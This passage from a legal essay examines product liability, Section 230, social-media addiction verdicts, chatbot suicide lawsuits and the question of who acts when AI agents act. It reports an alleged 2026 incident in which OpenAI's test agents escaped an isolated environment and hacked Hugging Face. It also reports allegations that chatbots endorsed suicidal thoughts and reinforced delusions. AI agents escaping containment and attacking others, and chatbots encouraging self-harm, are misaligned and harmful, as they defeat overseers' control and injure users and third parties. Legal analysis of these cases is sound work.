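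The European Court of Justice made much the same distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot fits both sides of this distinction. When it gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, it supplies information, as the mushroom guide did. But the parent uses it as a pilot uses a chart, to get an answer for one situation and act on it immediately.

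### A filter that recorded speed

Section 230 can bar even a sound product claim, and *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed plaintiffs how to avoid that. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users put their current speed on a picture. Snapchat gave out trophies without explaining how to earn them, and the parents of two of the men alleged that many users expected a reward for passing 100 miles an hour and that Snap knew this.

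The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed because the parents were suing over Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product, not treating it as the publisher of someone else's information. Snap could have met that duty without monitoring or deleting anything its users sent, and it had created the filter and the trophies itself.

A practical check based on this reasoning is whether the company could have fixed the alleged defect without looking at anybody's posts. It could remove a speed filter that way, but not videos of a dangerous stunt. It is much harder to apply the check to a system that picks the stunt video out of millions and shows it to a twelve-year-old, and much of the later litigation is about such systems.

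The Ninth Circuit decided only the Section 230 question, at the pleading stage. It did not decide whether Snap had been careless, and because the parents had sued for negligent design, it did not need to decide whether Snapchat was a product. But the ruling gave plaintiffs' lawyers a strong reason to frame their complaints as being about design.

### Two courts, the same apps

Hundreds of families followed that route, alleging that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were built to keep children using them compulsively, and that this caused depression, eating disorders and self-harm. Their lawsuits were grouped before two judges, Carolyn Kuhl in state court in Los Angeles and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in Oakland. Both ruled at the pleading stage in the autumn of 2023, a month apart.

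Kuhl held that each platform, taken as a whole, was not a product. An endless feed is hard to compare with a mass-produced object, and its effect probably varies a lot between users. She dismissed the product liability claims but allowed ordinary negligence to proceed, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks. Her decision depended on the families blaming the design features themselves and not just what other people had posted. Their complaint was ambiguous about this in places, because they blamed eating disorders partly on time spent in the apps and partly on posts that glamorised being thin.

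In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for an "all or nothing" approach. She considered each alleged defect separately, first asking whether Section 230 or the First Amendment barred the claim. If neither did, she asked whether the feature was more like a tangible product or an idea.

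| Alleged defect | Could the product design claim proceed? |
|---|---|
| Weak parental controls and age checks | Yes |
| Few tools for users to limit their own time | Yes |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Yes |
| Filters that alter faces, with no label on the result | Yes |
| Feeds that never end | No, because of Section 230 |
| Algorithms that choose posts to keep people watching | No, because of Section 230 |
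| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | No, because of Section 230 |
| Timing notifications to draw people back | No, because of Section 230 for other users' posts and the First Amendment for the platform's own messages |

Her comparisons were homely. Plenty of physical goods have parental locks, for example, such as medicine bottles that small children cannot open.

Both California courts let the families proceed, but they differed on product liability and on the endless feed. The Oakland court allowed product liability claims but excluded the feed, while the Los Angeles court allowed only negligence claims but let them include it. A lawyer advising Instagram on that feature would have had to give different advice for each court. When Meta later asked for summary judgment in Los Angeles, Kuhl (2026) refused in *Minute Order*, partly because testimony about infinite scrolling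 left a factual dispute that affected the Section 230 defence.

The federal method is more useful to an engineer because it provides a list of features. Its weakness is that it separates features that the families claimed worked together. A notification, for example, brings a child back to an endless feed. If a judge removes one of those features before trial, the jury may be left with a harm that no remaining feature could have caused. Plaintiffs can also get around the list by claiming a failure to warn. In a 2024 ruling on claims by state attorneys general, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the argument that Meta should have warned people about the addictive effect of features it could not be sued for designing.

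Kuhl's method avoids dividing an app into features, but the jury must separate design from content, and the company doesn't learn which feature to change. No appeals court has chosen between the two methods. In August, the Ninth Circuit ruled in the federal litigation on when companies can appeal over Section 230, and dismissed Meta's appeals as too early (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

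### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The first of the Los Angeles cases went to trial in early 2026. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was 20. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, she said she had used the platforms compulsively since she was six. She blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, recommendations and beauty filters, and said her diagnoses included anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

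Meta and YouTube contested causation, arguing that K.G.M. kept watching because she liked the content, not because of the scrolling mechanism, and that no warning would have changed her behaviour (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

News accounts disagree about what the jury found on March 25. The legal information site Exlitem reported that jurors did not find either company negligent in design or operation and faulted them only for their warnings. That is wrong. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jury answered "yes" to all seven questions:

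1. Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram.
2. That negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
3. Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way.
4. Meta knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger.
5. Meta failed to warn of it adequately.
6. A reasonable platform designer or operator would have given a warning or instructions.
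7. The failure to warn was also a substantial factor in the harm.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) has the same seven answers. The votes were ten to two, and California requires nine votes for a verdict in a civil case.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Jurors also found clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both Meta and YouTube, which allowed punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

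In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not deal with a company's design choices and that she had repeatedly told jurors to disregard content (Insurance Journal, 2026). On punitive damages, she found substantial evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of minors, as quoted by K.G.M.'s lawyers in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2026). *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reported in July that both companies were still challenging the verdict. No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December.

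The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) reads the verdict as applying a centuries-old duty to act reasonably to something jurors use every day. That reading is accurate, and it helps explain why losing the "product" argument in 2023 did so little damage to the families' case, since negligence also covers design and warnings.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, is more critical in *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. It thinks that calling an app addictive should not be enough to win. A plaintiff should also have to name the feature at fault, show that the company could have foreseen the danger and taken a sensible precaution, and prove that its failure to do so caused the injury. The institute has a point about the verdict form, which asked about "the design or operation of Instagram" and never about any one feature. Meta's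 engineers cannot tell from the form whether the jury objected to the scrolling, the filters or the notifications. This vagueness may also help the companies. If an appeals court decides that Section 230 protects endless feeds, it will not be able to tell whether the jury would have reached the same verdict without considering them.

Kuhl chose K.G.M.'s case as a test for thousands of others, but one jury's answers do not bind the next. The following tests produced no verdicts:

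- A second Los Angeles plaintiff, a Florida minor, dropped his or her claims against Meta in July, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*.
- An 18-year-old from Mississippi settled with Meta during jury selection in the autumn, as MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported. Snap then settled with her and another plaintiff, which ended that trial before it began, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.
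- In the federal litigation, a rural Kentucky school district settled the month before its trial. Fortune (2026) puts the number of similar cases at 1,200.

The settlements suggest that the companies take the risk of another verdict seriously. They also leave lawyers with only one jury verdict to use in valuing the remaining cases.

### The Character.AI case

A social media company can argue that other people's posts did the harm, but a chatbot company cannot easily do so because its own system writes the words. Its better argument is that words and ideas are not a product, which worked for the publisher of the mushroom book.

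*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first serious test of that argument. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, some based on characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. Those alleged defects included the lack of proper age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the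 output was speech.

The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes. It works badly for the most serious allegation in cases like this, that a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager as if it were a person who loves him. That manner is a design choice, since developers train for it and could train against it, but it also consists entirely of words. Conway did not have to resolve this difficulty at the pleading stage, and the question never reached a jury.

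Conway's ruling on Google could matter to every company that supplies models to others. Character.AI's founders had worked on their technology at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later provided computing services. Under an established rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google both as a component maker and for aiding and abetting.

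Cardozo left that question open in 1916, when he declined to say whether the company that made the Buick's wheel would also be liable. Today, a model developer's relationship with the app maker is likely to matter. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of app makers can argue that it had no part in designing their apps. That argument is harder to make if its engineers helped a customer adapt the model for a companion app for teenagers.

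In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. *Garcia* therefore remains a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and no higher court reviewed it. Lawyers still cite it often because there are few other rulings on the question.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

More than a dozen cases against OpenAI are now before one judge in San Francisco as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The court coordinated the first twelve in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

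The best known is the claim by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help with a note, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's formal answer, filed in November 2025, denied that it caused his death and made several arguments:

- Adam had been at serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it so.
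- ChatGPT urged him to get help more than 100 times.
- He broke the terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18, prohibit using the service for self-harm and forbid people to get around its safeguards.
- The terms also tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.
- Section 230 bars the claims.

Causation is probably OpenAI's best argument, as it was for Meta and YouTube, because jurors would have to decide what a teenager already in danger would have done without the chatbot. The hundred referrals could help either side, because they show that OpenAI had built a safeguard but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

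The argument from the terms of use is weaker. Product liability generally covers misuse that the maker could foresee, and a teenager ignoring a rule about parental consent is easy to foresee. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI designed it to work.

Terms of use are even less help when the victim never accepted them. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* compares the two lawsuits that followed. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother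 was spying on him. Like Donald MacPherson, Adams had no contract with the defendant. Under Cardozo's opinion, that does not bar her estate's claim, but the estate must still show that ChatGPT was defective and that it contributed to her death.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second lawsuit because of the first, which is in state court. He refused in April 2026 because the state case would not resolve every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned the overlap between the two cases, so it is not evidence that Seeborg thinks ChatGPT is a product, or a defective one.

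The litigation over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raises a harder problem, because the user attacked strangers. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

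Older cases give OpenAI some support. After a 14-year-old killed three students at a Kentucky school, the students' parents sued companies that made or distributed video games, a film and websites he had used. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit rejected the claims because the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting, and because the ideas and images in their work were not products. But a chatbot receives every message a user sends, whereas a game company in the 1990s learned nothing from a player after the sale. The facts of the Florida case, especially what the gunman typed, should therefore matter more than the facts of the Kentucky case could.

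The plaintiff's best analogy may be with a therapist. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt the rule in 1991, partly because violence is hard to predict. The comparison is also imperfect because a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI's systems handle messages from hundreds of millions of people, many of them writing thrillers or venting about a boss. If OpenAI had to report every alarming conversation, many innocent people would be reported to the police. A duty to stop helping once a plan is explicit would do much less harm and fit the ordinary law of design better than a duty to warn.

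The number of plaintiffs is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new complaints that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in one week in October 2026. Many of the states' allegations repeat ones they had just settled with Meta. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the San Francisco families as finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible at all. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and no jury has heard any of these cases.

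### How much have courts decided?

Sorted by stage, the cases have settled less than their number suggests.

| Case | How far it got | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winter* | Summary judgment, upheld on appeal | The ideas in a book are not a product | Whether software is |
| *Lemmon* | Appeal at the pleading stage | Section 230 did not bar a claim about Snap's own filter | Whether Snap was careless |
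| The federal social media order of 2023 | Pleading stage | Some alleged features could support product liability claims | Whether any of them was defective or hurt anyone |
| *K.G.M.* | Jury verdict, which the companies are challenging | Both companies were negligent and failed to warn, and this harmed her | Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment should have prevented the verdict |
| *Garcia* | Pleading stage, then settlement | The allegations about the app could support a product liability claim | Whether they were true |
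| ChatGPT cases in San Francisco | Coordination | One judge will handle them | Everything about liability |
| Soelberg's estate | Early procedural ruling | The federal case can run beside the state one | Everything about liability |
| Florida State University | Motion to dismiss | Nothing yet | Whether OpenAI owed the victims any duty |

The only finding that an app's design injured somebody comes from a court that had ruled the app was not a product. The product label therefore matters less to a plaintiff in California than one might expect from the debate over it. It matters more to someone who wants to sue a company further up the supply chain, such as a model supplier, without proving that it was careless.

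The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers medically recognised harm to mental health. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European judges who get a case like Adam Raine's will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of the software or information.

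## Who is treated as acting when an AI agent acts?

When an AI agent buys a product, rejects a job application or breaks into a computer, a court may have to decide who acted. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada seemed to suggest that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the idea. The other candidates are the user who gave the instruction, the company that runs the agent and the developer of its underlying model.

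The word "agent" is confusing here because lawyers have long used it for a person or company that acts on behalf of another. A buyer who signs an order for a department store is the store's agent, so the store has to pay. A program cannot be an agent in that sense. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it. That approach is easy to apply to a pocket calculator, but harder to apply when one person chooses the goal and a company's servers determine every step towards it.

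### Trespass by email and robot

When automated messages and programs began to bother computer owners in the 1990s, American judges turned to an old doctrine, trespass to chattels, which covers deliberate interference with someone's movable property. Unlike trespass to land, it normally requires some harm. In a standard example, a child who climbs on a neighbour's large dog and pulls its ears has committed no trespass if the dog is unhurt.

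In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), Cyber Promotions sent bulk email advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers. When CompuServe told it to stop, it sent more and disguised where they came from. CompuServe's computers still worked, but a federal trial judge in Ohio found enough harm for a preliminary injunction because the messages took up disk space and processing power and led some subscribers to cancel their accounts.

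*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) extended the doctrine. Bidder's Edge collected listings from many auction sites so people could compare them on one page. Its robots, programs that fetch web pages automatically, sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of all the requests eBay received. When eBay tried to block them, Bidder's Edge sent them through other computers. Judge Ronald Whyte, who had also decided *Netcom*, saw little harm in that load alone. But he expected other companies to copy Bidder's Edge if he allowed it, and thought the combined load might slow or crash eBay's system. He ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, and the companies settled before an appeals court ruled.

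In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that an owner who sues over unwanted use of its computers must show damage to them or interference with how they work. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel told him to stop and argued that its staff had wasted time reading the messages and trying to block them. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, finding that Intel's real complaint was about what the messages said. The majority accepted the earlier decisions only as cases in which the load had impaired the computers or probably would.

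A shop that wants to keep out AI shopping agents would therefore find it hard to win under this doctrine in California. If agents account for 1% of its traffic and its site runs normally, the shop needs evidence that agent traffic is likely to grow enough to disrupt the site, not just proof that it asked agents to stay away.

These courts spent little time on who had trespassed. Bidder's Edge's robots fetched pages without a human watching, but the company had clearly sent them.

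### What counts as access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the anti-hacking statute, gives website owners another legal claim. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and a victim can usually sue if the losses reach $5,000. The owner does not have to show that its computers slowed down.

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In 2008, with its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures got around the block. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission may have been enough at first, but was not enough after Facebook expressly refused permission. The judges compared the company to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box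 but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban that person whatever the friend wants.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that someone who may open a file does not break the federal anti-hacking law by opening it for a bad reason. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but department policy did not allow him to use it for that purpose. The Court described access as a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can close the gate, or whether a contract can too.

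Both decisions were mainly about authorization. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the judges in *Power Ventures* assumed without much analysis that the company had accessed Facebook. They had little reason to look closer, because Power Ventures' own computers had connected to the site. With an AI agent, one company may direct the activity while someone else's computer connects to the site.

### Amazon against Perplexity

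Perplexity, the AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, which the courts called the Assistant. It can shop on Amazon for a user in a repeating series of steps:

1. The user types a request, such as "find a cheap desk lamp on Amazon".
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions for navigating the site.
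4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer crime statute. According to an article on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as a human shopper, and Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

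On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of those accounts and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it heard Perplexity's appeal. At the June hearing, one of the judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old computer fraud law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

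The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The panel of judges gave several reasons for thinking that Amazon would probably lose:

- The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool.
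- The user's browser contacted Amazon, and Perplexity's servers did not. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers.
- *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization. The panel found a closer comparison in a case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.
- The CFAA is a criminal statute, and judges resolve real doubt about such a statute in the defendant's favour, a principle called lenity. Amazon's reading could have made criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

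Even if an AI agent is a tool, a court must still decide who was using it. In this case the user chose the lamp, while Perplexity's servers worked out how to get to it. The panel treated the user as the one acting, largely because of the route the data took.

That is a sensible reading of "access", but it fits California's statute less well, because the state law also covers someone who knowingly causes another person's computer to be accessed. A company that sends the instructions for each step could easily be described as causing the access. The panel still thought the user was the relevant person under that law too. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that the state law is broader.

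### Where does a tool become an actor?

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before them, which makes it hard to apply to products that work differently. They also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

| How an invented shopping agent works | Who contacts the shop | Probable answer on the panel's reasoning |
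|---|---|---|
| It runs in the customer's browser and gets instructions from the company's servers | The customer's computer | The customer accesses the shop |
| It runs in a browser on the company's servers, and the customer only types a request | The company's computer | Uncertain, but the company is at much greater risk |
| It checks prices every night on the company's servers, although no customer has asked | The company's computer | The company accesses the shop |

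A customer might not notice any difference between the first two products. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that designs that keep the user's device as the point of contact are less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA. That advice is useful, but it gives companies a legal reason to choose a design regardless of how well it protects the customer or the shop.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Shopify decision, thinks the boundary is too vague. In comments beneath McCarthy's post, he writes that a provider that helps its users enough will cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits. Courts have faced this question before. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that customers of a remote video recorder, not the cable company that owned it, made the copies, because the customers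 pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster had won a case against a company that, as Goldman understands the unclear facts, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks.

Goldman's objection is fair, though the panel did give companies one factor they can identify fairly easily, which is the computer that makes the connection. It also relied on the Assistant's need for direction from the user, without explaining how much direction is enough. That is a problem because agents increasingly work for hours on a single short instruction. A full test would have been hard to write on this record, since the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction and only one product.

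The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, thinks the decision is right both legally and technically because users operate the tool. But the panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept, so a shopper who sends an agent to the site could be breaking a contract.

An earlier dispute suggests that contract claims can matter a lot. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the CFAA by copying public pages from LinkedIn. The trial judge then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

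Amazon's case also continues. The appeals judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss, according to the law firm ZwillGen. ComplexDiscovery reports that they also did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA that Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

### A software company that screens job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal trial judge in California treated a software supplier as more than the maker of a tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

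American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, in the older sense of people or companies that act for them. Workday argued that it only supplied software to the employers that made the decisions. In July 2024, at the pleading stage, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. She held that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. A company would not be an agent merely because an employer used its spreadsheet to sort applicants.

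Lin treated Workday, the company, as the agent, not its software. The Ninth Circuit also did not treat software as a person in the Amazon case, but it looked at which computer had made the connection, while Lin looked at which job the employers had delegated. Under her approach, Perplexity's control over every step would probably have counted for more in the Amazon case. The difference comes partly from the statutes, because the discrimination laws mention agents and the CFAA's ban on access does not.

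Under Lin's approach, an employer that uses biased software remains liable for its own hiring, but the supplier may be liable too, which makes it harder for each to blame the other. In 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

Sometimes it is clear who acted, but the court has to decide what that person knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court decided a dispute that arose from a few minutes of automated cryptocurrency trading.

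B2C2 traded on an exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2's program normally set prices from market data, but Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had programmed it to offer one ether for 10 bitcoin if the data ran out. The real price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its own price data, and the exchange's software automatically sold off the holdings of two customers who had borrowed to trade. With almost no other offers available, the software accepted B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

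Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the other traders had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore's common law, such a mistake voids a contract only if the other side actually knew of it. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input, and it had no thoughts of its own. The majority therefore asked what its programmer, Boonen, knew or believed when he wrote it, and whether he learned anything relevant before the trades. They found that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2, not to exploit a mistake. The contracts stood, and B2C2 won on that claim by four votes to one.

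Lord Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to rely on what Boonen had believed months earlier. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes a line of code that sets its price. Suppose a hotel's booking agent mistakenly offers rooms at $3 a night instead of $300. A traveller's agent records in its notes that the price must be an error, then books 40 rooms while the traveller is asleep. No programmer chose that response, and no human knew about the mistake. The hotel might have to honour the booking under the majority's method, but it could cancel under Lord Mance's approach.

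Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviews it. A hotel booking made this way can therefore be valid, but the law leaves open the harder question of whether the hotel can get out of this one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models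 it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

California filed that lawsuit on November 16. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, traditionally something like blocking a highway. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the doctrine to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. A nuisance claim suits the state because a judge can order a company to remove a continuing danger.

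OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Two lawsuits by nonprofit groups preceded the state's. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September, relying on California's computer crime statute. Four other groups then sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), covers a wider set of incidents. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in any of the three cases.

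The possible theories are easiest to compare if one imagines that Hugging Face itself is suing OpenAI for the cost of the attack.

### The hacking statute

OpenAI would get limited help from *Amazon v. Perplexity*. If AI agents are tools, someone must have been using them, and no outside customer gave the instructions here. OpenAI built the models, set the tests and ran the agents on its own systems.

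OpenAI's better defence is that the CFAA requires intentional access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed far more computers than he expected. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the statute did not require him to intend the damage as well. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently meant its agents to stay inside the test.

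Hugging Face's CFAA claim would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If employees understood those signs and let the agents carry on, Hugging Face could argue that the continued access was intentional. If they missed the signs, the claim would probably fail, however careless they were.

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, LASST relies on this section to answer the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But a plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim. California's computer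 crime statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and section 1714.46 doesn't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

### Ordinary carelessness

A negligence claim avoids that difficulty because it does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted or knew about an attack. Hugging Face would have to show that a careful lab would have isolated or watched the agents better, and that this would have prevented or limited the attack.

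California would have a strong claim if it can prove its allegations that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during tests and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI can still contest foreseeability and causation, which section 1714.46 expressly allows. It can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, perhaps by leaving credentials exposed.

A lab would gain little by arguing that every lab has the same problem, because Learned Hand held in the tugboat case that a whole industry can be careless. Public reports of similar incidents also make the next one easier to foresee, so the same duty of care requires more precautions without any new rule.

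The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. In 2019 California's highest court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI might argue that the cost of investigating an attack and replacing passwords is also a purely financial loss. Hugging Face would answer that the agents interfered with its own computers. Both sides could cite *Hamidi*, the case about the Intel emails, on whether that interference counts as harm to property.

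### Liability without fault

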